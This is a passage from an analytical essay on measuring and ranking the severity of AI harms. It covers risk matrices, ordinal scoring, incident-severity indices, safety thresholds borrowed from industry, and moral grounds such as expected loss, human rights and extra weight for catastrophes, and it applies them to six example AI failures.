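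Lord's example works because the complaint is about the numbers themselves, whereas a severity rating stands for harm. An average of ratings therefore measures harm only if the gaps between the numbers match the gaps in harm. The simulations are not very reassuring either, because AI failures range from a rude reply to a possible mass killing, so the gaps in harm between levels could be enormous.

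Velleman and Wilkinson also quote Louis Guttman, who thought researchers should state what they want to minimise instead of asking which calculations the rules permit. For severity ratings, a regulator could state how many level 3 incidents it considers as bad as one level 5 incident. Others could then dispute that number.

### Cox's conditions for a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a risk rating, often shown as green, yellow or red. NIST's tables in the hiring case work similarly.

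*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but a single ounce is negligible, so the matrix rates the first leak medium and the second high. Yet the leak rated medium loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other. A matrix could similarly underrate a chatbot that does a little harm in each of a million conversations.

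The risk analyst Tony Cox examined when such errors are avoidable (Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*). The analysis treats risk as probability multiplied by severity, with both running from 0 to 1. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), explains the three conditions that Cox imposes:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
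- **Betweenness.** A small increase in probability and severity cannot move a risk straight from green to red.
- **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks should have the same colour, at least where the colour is red or green.

No grid can give all equal risks the same colour. A risk of 0.2 can come from 0.4 × 0.5 or 0.2 × 1, and all such combinations lie on a downward-sloping curve, which rectangular cells cannot follow. Cox therefore relaxes the colouring condition for the intermediate cells.

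A red cell cannot share an edge with a green one, because a curve of equal risk that crosses the edge leaves some larger risks on the green side and some smaller ones on the red side. A red cell also cannot be in the bottom row or the left column. Both axes start at zero, so the curve for a very small risk passes through every cell in that row and column, including the green one in the bottom-left corner.

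With all three conditions, the whole bottom row and left column must be green, and the next row and column cannot contain red. A 3×3 matrix with three colours has only one possible pattern:

| Probability | Severity 0 to 0.33 | Severity 0.33 to 0.67 | Severity 0.67 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to 0.33 | Green | Green | Green |

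A 4×4 matrix also has one pattern and a 5×5 matrix has two, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*.

Even the permitted pattern can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A 30% chance of a harm of 1, the worst on the scale, is a risk of 0.3, but its cell is green. A 35% chance of a harm of 0.35 is a risk of only about 0.12, but its cell is yellow.

Many real matrices do not meet Cox's conditions. JPT's *Risk management* reviewed papers from the oil industry and found that most contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

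### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox found that a typical risk matrix may clearly and correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The comparisons can be even less reliable when frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe Cox's example. It uses a 2×2 matrix and assumes that frequency = z − severity, where z is a constant. The matrix gives a medium rating when one input is high and the other low, and a low rating when both are low. With z = 0.75 and the line between low and high at 0.5, some possible hazards are:

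| Severity | Frequency | Risk | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

Here every hazard that the matrix rates medium has a smaller risk than every hazard it rates low. Using the matrix to pick the worse of a medium and a low hazard would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

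This relationship between frequency and severity is common, partly because organisations work hardest to make serious harms rare. Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. Severity and frequency had a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix correctly separated the real low and medium risks. However, its low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

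The researchers found a reversal only after adding four artificial hazards that fitted the trend. Two of these were rated medium, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. The test shows that Cox's problem can occur with realistic numbers, but not that it is common. The result also depended on the researchers' own severity values, which they set at powers of ten.

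### The case for keeping matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, considers matrices effective for presenting data and getting quick results in a workshop. Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but compares them to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how people use the drug. By this analogy, critics who test a poorly defined matrix without the information behind it learn little about how a matrix works when used by people who know their hazards.

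Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, as long as the results "inform, but not drive" decisions. They cite E. S. Levine's proposal to use logarithmic axes, on which each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. Logarithmic axes reduce the problem of very different risks sharing a cell. They also remove one of Cox's restrictions, because a logarithmic axis has no zero and the curve for a small risk does not have to cross the whole bottom row.

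Using larger cells for larger risks can also help people read a matrix, though the effect appears modest. In the Winton Centre's study *The Risk Matrix*, people who used a matrix with this design answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. Guessing would give about nine correct answers if each question had two options. The UK government used this design in its 2020 National Risk Register.

These are good reasons to use a matrix to start a discussion, but not to trigger a duty automatically, because then nobody would discuss the rating before it took effect.

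### Multiplying ranked scores

Engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis to decide which faults to fix first. They score each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. The scores are ranks, so the product depends on which numbers label them, just as the averages did.

The example below compares two hypothetical faults. The last column replaces each rank with two raised to the power of that rank, so 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4 and 10 becomes 1,024.

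| Fault | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product of ranks | Product of new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 | 16,384 |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 | 4,096 |

Replacing the original ranks with the new labels moves priority from Y to X. Krisper adds that the severity ranking puts annoyances and safety failures on one scale, and that easier detection lowers the total without making the harm less severe.

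The car safety standard ISO 26262 adds its ranks for severity, exposure and controllability instead. Adding ranks is easier to justify, because it is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities if every step up in rank multiplies the quantity by the same factor. But the boundaries between ranks have to be clear. Krisper points out that one exposure level covers events that happen a few times a year and the next covers events that happen once a month or more, with no exact line between them. A one-point change can lower a product's safety class and halve the development effort.

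The CVSS formula also multiplies numbers that stand for labels, although its numbers are not evenly spaced.

### AI Harmonics and the order of harms

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for AI harms that is meant to require only their order of severity. The paper uses 816 annotations of incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. In these annotations, experts recorded the type of harm and the group affected.

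The researchers ranked harm to nine groups from least to most severe: artists and content creators, subjects, business, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public.

Suppose there are M groups, and f_k is the share of annotations for one type of harm that involve the group at rank k. The method draws a curve through these points, starting at (0, 0):

(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_k, k ÷ M)

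The score, called AIH, is the area under the curve. If straight lines connect the points, each group adds an area of f_k × (k − ½) ÷ M. The total is therefore:

AIH = (average rank − ½) ÷ M

Changing the labels does not affect this score, because the formula always replaces them with the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on. But averaging those ranks treats every step as equal, the assumption the researchers wanted to avoid. In the earlier example, system A would score (3 − 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.50 and system B about 0.37. A would rank as worse even if a level 5 harm were 10,000 times as bad as a level 1 harm.

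Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention.

That conclusion depends on ranking harms by who suffers them rather than how badly. With this order, a minor harm to the general public counts for more than a worker's death. The researchers call the order illustrative and let users choose another. Depending on the order, the political score can range from 0.13 to 0.86. Reversing the order changes each score to 1 minus its old value, so political harm falls to 0.15, the lowest score, and financial harm becomes the highest at 0.49.

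Vei and colleagues also tested smaller changes. The ranking of harms stayed almost the same when they swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, and the highest and lowest categories did not change when they removed 80% of the annotations. The method is therefore robust to missing data and minor disagreements, but not to a basic disagreement about whose harm is worse.

### Lorenz zonoids and several ratings at once

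*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends this work to incidents with several severity ratings. It uses 1,498 incidents from MIT's tracker, which rates ten types of harm from 0 to 5. Each type has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the report.

Economists use a Lorenz curve to show how unequally people share income. A Lorenz zonoid does the same for several quantities at once. For each type of harm, the researchers made a table with a row for each severity level from 1 to 5 and columns for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Each cell contained a number of incidents. For every possible group of k rows out of n, they calculated a point:

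(k ÷ n, share of direct total, share of indirect total, share of inferred total)

Five rows give 2^5 = 32 possible groups, including the empty one. The zonoid is the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. To get a single number, the researchers used two indices of concentration. One of them, the relative distance-Gini, is:

R = 1 ÷ (2dn²) × Σ_i Σ_j √[Σ_s ((a_is − a_js) ÷ ā_s)²]

Here a_is is the number of incidents at level i in column s, ā_s is the average for that column, d is the number of columns and n is the number of rows. The index is 0 if every level has the same number of incidents, and it rises as incidents concentrate at fewer levels.

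| Type of harm | AIH for direct harm | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588, the highest of ten | 0.3592, the lowest of ten |
| Financial | 0.3063 | 0.3909 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 0.4377 |
| Environmental | 0.2499, the lowest of ten | 0.4612, the highest of ten |

The other index, based on volume, puts all ten types of harm in exactly the reverse of their order on direct AIH. The results differ so much because the formula compares the numbers of incidents at different levels but ignores which level is worse. Swapping the counts for levels 1 and 5 would not change the result. For example, the distance-Gini would be 0.4619 whether every incident were at level 1 or every incident were at level 5.

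Environmental harm has a high value, close to that figure, mainly because its ratings are consistently low, with nearly all at level 1. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve closer examination, but they caution that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity and recommend considering AIH as well.

The zonoid method avoids assuming equal gaps between severity levels, but only by ignoring their order. It also weights direct, indirect and inferred harm equally and treats concentration as a possible reason to act.

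### What a tenfold scale would need

Each of the seven levels of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's leaflet of the same name. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents.

If each level on an AI scale were ten times as severe as the level below it, the second set of labels in the earlier example would be correct, and system B would be far worse than system A. One level 5 incident would be as severe as 100 level 3 incidents, so regulators could convert the ratings and add them up.

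INES only partly supports such calculations. The IAEA considers an event's effects on people and the environment, on radiological barriers and controls, and on "defence in depth", the layers of protection against an accident. Radiation dose is measured in physical units, but there is no physical unit for a backup system failure that injures nobody. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* notes that only some of the quantitative criteria are logarithmic and warns against reading the levels as fixed multiples of one another.

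For AI, a tenfold scale would be easiest to build for deaths or financial losses. If levels 1 to 4 started at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths, a single death linked to a chatbot would be at level 1. An event that killed 51 people, the fewest that would exceed California's general threshold, would be at level 2. The "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would start at level 4.

Measuring other harms would require more data, such as how many people an incident affected, how badly and for how long. Researchers would then have to check that the typical measured harm rises about tenfold from one level to the next. To include near misses, as INES does, they would also need to know which safeguards failed and which still worked, and developers hold much of that information.

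Ratings would also have to be more accurate. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that the language model behind MIT's tracker rated the severity of about 20% of incidents one or two points higher or lower than a human did. If each point meant a tenfold increase in severity, those ratings would be off by a factor of 10 or 100.

Even accurate scales for each type of harm would not show how a level 4 loss of privacy compares with a level 4 injury, and Mylius does not claim that the tracker's levels are equivalent across categories. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows a single matrix for different kinds of loss if they can be expressed in a common measure, such as money. An overall AI scale would also need a common measure for injuries, lost privacy and lost opportunities.

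## Moral and economic grounds for ranking harms

A common measure for injuries, lost privacy and lost opportunities requires a view about what makes one harm worse than another. The four main candidates are expected loss, the rights at stake, the special badness of catastrophes, and public judgement. They produce the same order for some of the six failures and opposite orders for others.

### Expected loss in one unit

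To calculate an expected loss, an analyst multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. All the losses have to be in the same unit, such as money. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. This is the value of removing small risks from many people, such as a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from each of 100,000 people, rather than the price of a particular person's life.

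Health economists often count healthy years of life instead. A death counts as the loss of all the healthy years the person would have had, and a year of illness counts as the loss of a fraction of a healthy year, depending on its severity. The hypothetical example below compares a rare disaster with a common small harm. It assumes a month of distress takes away 0.01 healthy years, about four days.

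| | Rare disaster | Common distress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in a year | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |
| People harmed | 10,000 die | 1 million have a month of distress |
| Healthy years lost per person | 40 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss | 400 years | 10,000 years |

By this measure, the distress is 25 times as bad as the disaster. The disaster would be worse only if its probability were above 1 in 40.

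The main argument for ranking harms by expected loss is that it counts a year of anyone's life equally, however dramatic the cause of death. A regulator who spends most of a budget on frightening but unlikely events may save fewer people than one who allocates it by expected loss.

This arithmetic needs good probabilities, and few exist for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked AI experts about the chance of a catastrophe within five years. The paper describes their answers as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". An error that large could reverse any comparison between harms that differ by less than a factor of ten.

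A deeper objection is that a sum of losses leaves out how people came to suffer them. In the earlier examples, a retailer's CV-screening tool wrongly gave low ratings to 200 older applicants a year, and sepsis Tool A caused 1.5 expected deaths a year at one hospital. Those deaths cost £2.475 million at HSE's value, so the two failures would count as equally bad if each wrongful rating cost an applicant £12,375. But when an employer rejects one person, someone else usually gets the job, so an economist might count little net loss even if the rejection was because of age.

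Defenders of the method can reply that the analyst should put a price on discrimination too. British safety practice already departs from a plain balance of costs and benefits. A company must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE mentions a suggested ratio of up to ten to one for the highest risks. The reply works, but the price of discrimination would then depend on a moral judgement that the calculation cannot supply.

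### Human rights

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies judge the severity of a harm by how grave it is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and whether it can be put right. A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited.

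The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, has a similar method for AI called HUDERIA, which one of its committees adopted in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Assessors consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

These tests can capture harms that a financial measure misses. Vei and colleagues cite the Dutch welfare scandal, in which a risk prediction system wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. The state could repay the money the families lost, but that could not undo the unequal treatment they suffered.

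A rights-based approach guarantees each person some protection, whatever others would gain by removing it. HSE's 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* calls this an "equity-based criterion" and suggests limiting the annual risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk.

A limit on each person's risk can still allow many deaths in total. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a death. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, one person dies every century on average. If it sells 10 million equally safe cars, 100 people die every year. A chatbot with a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for each user would meet the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, but with a billion users it would cause 1,000 deaths a year.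 The UN's test of scope helps here because it is based on how many people are affected.

Critics can object that the tests, like the eleven factors in Article 7(2) of the AI Act, have no weights. Saeri and colleagues faced this difficulty when they wrote their severity scale, and asked how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression. HSE adds that equity-based decisions often rely on unrealistic worst cases, which can lead to precautions that cost far more than they are worth.

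UN guidance answers part of the objection by allowing a harm to count as severe on one test alone. An assessor can therefore put both a death and mass discrimination in the top class without weighing them against each other. But the guidance does not help a company choose between them if it can afford to fix only one.

### Extra weight for catastrophes

Some people think one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. Engineers can build this view into a limit with an FN curve, a graph of how often an activity is likely to cause an accident with N or more deaths.

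HSE proposes one point on such a graph. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident with at least 50 deaths is expected more than once in 5,000 years. This limit comes from a study of industrial sites on Canvey Island, near London, where British ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Its threshold of 50 deaths is close to California's minimum for catastrophic AI risk, but HSE also specifies a probability.

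A limit for every size of accident needs a line, not a point. TU Delft gives the general formula:

Probability of n or more deaths in a year ≤ C ÷ n^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets its slope. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, which gives large accidents no extra weight. If α is 2, it must be 100 times as rare. The Netherlands uses a C of 0.001 and an α of 2 for industrial sites. HSE's later guidance assumes a slope of 1, so its single point gives a C of 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01.

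| Deaths in one accident | British limit, α = 1 | Dutch line, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

The lines have different legal roles, so they differ less in practice than in the table. Dutch authorities may approve a site above their line if they justify the decision, and they must also justify accepting risks below it.

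The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for giving extra weight to catastrophic risks. In one of his examples, a government can remove one of three risks: a certainty of 200 deaths, a 50% chance of 400 deaths, or a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is 200 in every case. Sunstein would remove the third risk, because losing two-thirds of the US population would do far more than a million times as much harm to society as losing 200 people.

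*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies in which people made hypothetical choices about risks to others' lives. When the expected number of deaths was the same, people preferred the more catastrophic option in 13 results and preferred to avoid it in three, while the other three were mixed. People may prefer the more catastrophic option because it offers a better chance that nobody dies. Partly because of such research, HSE came to prefer using expected deaths over a formula that gives extra weight to large accidents.

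These experiments are weak evidence about the largest risks, since most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. More importantly, Sunstein's argument concerns the consequences of a disaster, not a dislike of large numbers. A society that loses most of its doctors, engineers and officials may be unable to recover. An analyst who could estimate those further losses could add them to the expected loss without changing the formula. Giving large disasters extra weight is a rough substitute for that estimate, which nobody has managed to make.

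### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Some researchers want similar limits for the most powerful AI models. A regulator or developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how an attack or accident could happen, and then work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds. This process would state the link between ability and risk, which developers' current thresholds mostly leave implicit.

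In a hypothetical example, a regulator applies HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year to attacks that kill at least 50 people. Researchers expect one serious attempt at a biological attack every 100 years, and 1% of attempts would succeed without AI.

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Yearly risk of an attack | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
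| Model with limited ability | 2% | 1 in 5,000 | Just |
| Model with greater ability | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | No |

The capability threshold would be the level of ability that raises the success rate to 2%. But if researchers expected an attempt every 20 years, the risk would be 1 in 2,000 without AI, and no model could meet the limit. The regulator would have to limit the added risk instead, which depends on the choice of baseline.

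The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes risk thresholds as the most direct link between risk and its effects on society, but hard to use because risk is difficult to estimate reliably. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests that, as a compromise for now, developers describe the harm as a scenario and give a number only for its probability. In the long run, it proposes a limit on probability multiplied by severity. If severity is measured in deaths, such a limit gives catastrophes no extra weight beyond their expected number of deaths.

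Little of this has reached practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 0% on whether it states a risk tolerance entirely in numbers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI.

A red line rules something out completely, as treaties do for chemical and biological weapons, so it doesn't require a probability. It still needs a clear boundary. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift" as too vague to enforce consistently.

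### Public judgement

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) explains that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, thought risk analysis had to account for public attitudes. People who bear a risk have a claim to help decide how much of it is acceptable. Surveys are one way to find out what they think.

The best-known surveys of severity concern crime. For *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang asked police officers, juvenile court judges and university students in the Philadelphia area to rate the seriousness of offences. They turned the ratings into scores that researchers could add up. A death scored 26, an injury that required a hospital stay scored 7 and a minor injury scored 1.

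Wolfgang and other researchers analysed a 1977 survey in which about 60,000 Americans rated the severity of 204 offences. A bombing that killed 20 people scored 72.1 and a fatal stabbing scored 35.7, so the bombing was rated about twice as serious although it killed 20 times as many people. A factory that knowingly polluted a city's water and killed 20 people scored only 39.1. The respondents seem to have considered the type of wrongdoing as well as the death toll.

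Two recent studies asked people about AI harms:

| | *PluriHarms* (2026) | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 online participants | 272 experts from 37 countries |
| Task | Rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100 | Spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity for each AI risk they knew about |
| Main result | Ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the harm levels the researchers had intended | The five highest risks had average severities of 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5 |
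| Disagreement | Greatest for prompts of medium to fairly high harm | Greatest over the chance of a catastrophe |

Neither study shows how the public would rank the six failures. *PluriHarms* covers requests to a chatbot, and Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who may be more worried than other people. Over three rounds, the experts discussed 24 types of risk, saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own.

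The five highest-rated risks were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. The averages were so close that their exact order means little. The order also changed with the question, as excessive reliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity but eighth when the experts chose the three that worried them most.

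The experts' scale shows how hard it is to combine different harms. Its top level began above 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. At HSE's value, a million deaths would cost £1.65 trillion, well over ten times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equally bad.

Wording can change people's choices even when the facts stay the same. Rheinberger and Treich describe Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment on two programmes to fight a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain result. When it described them as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

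Such results are a good reason not to set a legal threshold by opinion poll. They matter less for longer discussions in which people hear several descriptions of the same choice. *Bounding the Black Box* calls for structured public deliberation to agree on limits for failure rates, which engineers would then turn into standards. Specialists would still estimate the actual level of risk.

### The six failures under the four grounds

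The table below assumes that the allegations about the hiring tool and the chatbot are true. The ratings are rough judgements, and the last column is inferred from surveys that did not cover these cases.

| Failure | Expected loss | Human rights | Extra weight for catastrophes | Public judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool that rejects older applicants | Low to high, depending on how much each rejection costs | High, because of its scope | Low | Unclear |
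| Software that misses sepsis | High if missed cases delay treatment | High, because death is irreversible | Low, because patients die separately | High for a death, perhaps less without intent |
| Chatbot that encourages self-harm | High if widespread distress counts | High, because death is irreversible | Low, for the same reason as sepsis | High for a death |
| EchoLeak | Low, with no known victims | Low, though a real leak could be hard to remedy | Low | Unclear |
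| Model that could help make a biological weapon | Depends on the chance of an attack | High if an attack is plausible | High | High among experts |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Low for the damage done | Low for the damage done | High if it shows that worse could follow | High among experts for cyberattacks in general |

Some harms rank in the same order on every moral and economic ground. A death from missed sepsis or a chatbot's encouragement is worse than EchoLeak, which has no known victims, and worse than the damage at Hugging Face. A sepsis tool that misses ten times as many cases as an otherwise identical tool is worse. These comparisons are easy because either one side has more of the same harm or the other has little known harm.

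The biological model and the sepsis software are harder to compare. If the sepsis software causes 150 expected deaths a year across 100 hospitals, and the biological model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, the risk of attack adds 10 expected deaths a year. The sepsis software is then 15 times as bad by expected loss.

The result changes if a regulator weights each event by the number of deaths squared, as a slope of 2 implies. The sepsis deaths happen separately and still count as 150, while the attack counts as:

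0.001 × 10,000² = 100,000

The model is now more than 600 times as bad. The order changes once the power is above about 1.3, so a modest extra weight for large events is enough to change it.

Two harms from the same chatbot can switch rank depending on how severity is measured. In the earlier calculation, a month of distress for a million people amounted to a loss of 10,000 healthy years, the same as 250 deaths at 40 years each. Under the UN's test of remedy, suicide ranks as more severe because many distressed people recover. A company with limited staff would have to choose between reducing distress across all its users and preventing a small number of suicides.

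Whether the hiring tool's failure ranks as more severe than the sepsis software's depends mainly on the monetary value assigned to a wrongful rejection. Giving extra weight to catastrophes does not help rank them, because neither failure kills many people at once.

The break-in's place depends on whether the rating also covers what similar models might do next.

### Severity as a guide to the response

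Another view is that severity ratings should guide action, so different tasks need different scales. The procedure that Gomez and colleagues tested put a case connected with a school shooting in the lowest group. That makes sense as a decision about international action, though it would be absurd as a judgement of how bad the shooting was.

HSE combines several grounds. It treats an activity above a certain level of risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, which protects each person's rights. In the range below that, companies must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which is mainly a question of expected loss. Good technical practice matters at every level of risk.

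In Dutch flood protection, engineers calculate limits on each resident's risk and on the risk of disasters with many deaths, as well as the most economical level of protection. They can then apply whichever of the three is strictest. In TU Delft's example, the individual limit matters most where a flood would kill fewer than about ten people, and the limit on large disasters where it would kill many.

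An AI regulator could similarly guarantee every job applicant a minimum standard of fairness, use expected loss to decide which hospital software to inspect first, and limit the probability of a catastrophe from frontier models. It would not need a single ranking of harms to apply these rules, but it would still have to divide its budget between them.

Defining severity by the response could make a harm look minor just because nobody has a good response to it. Saeri and colleagues point out that a catastrophic risk that nobody can reduce might call for restrictions on the technology itself, while a moderate risk might be easy to fix. An authority could record how bad a harm is separately from how urgently someone should act. It made sense to fix EchoLeak quickly because of its critical score, but that score would be a poor reason to consider the flaw worse than a death.
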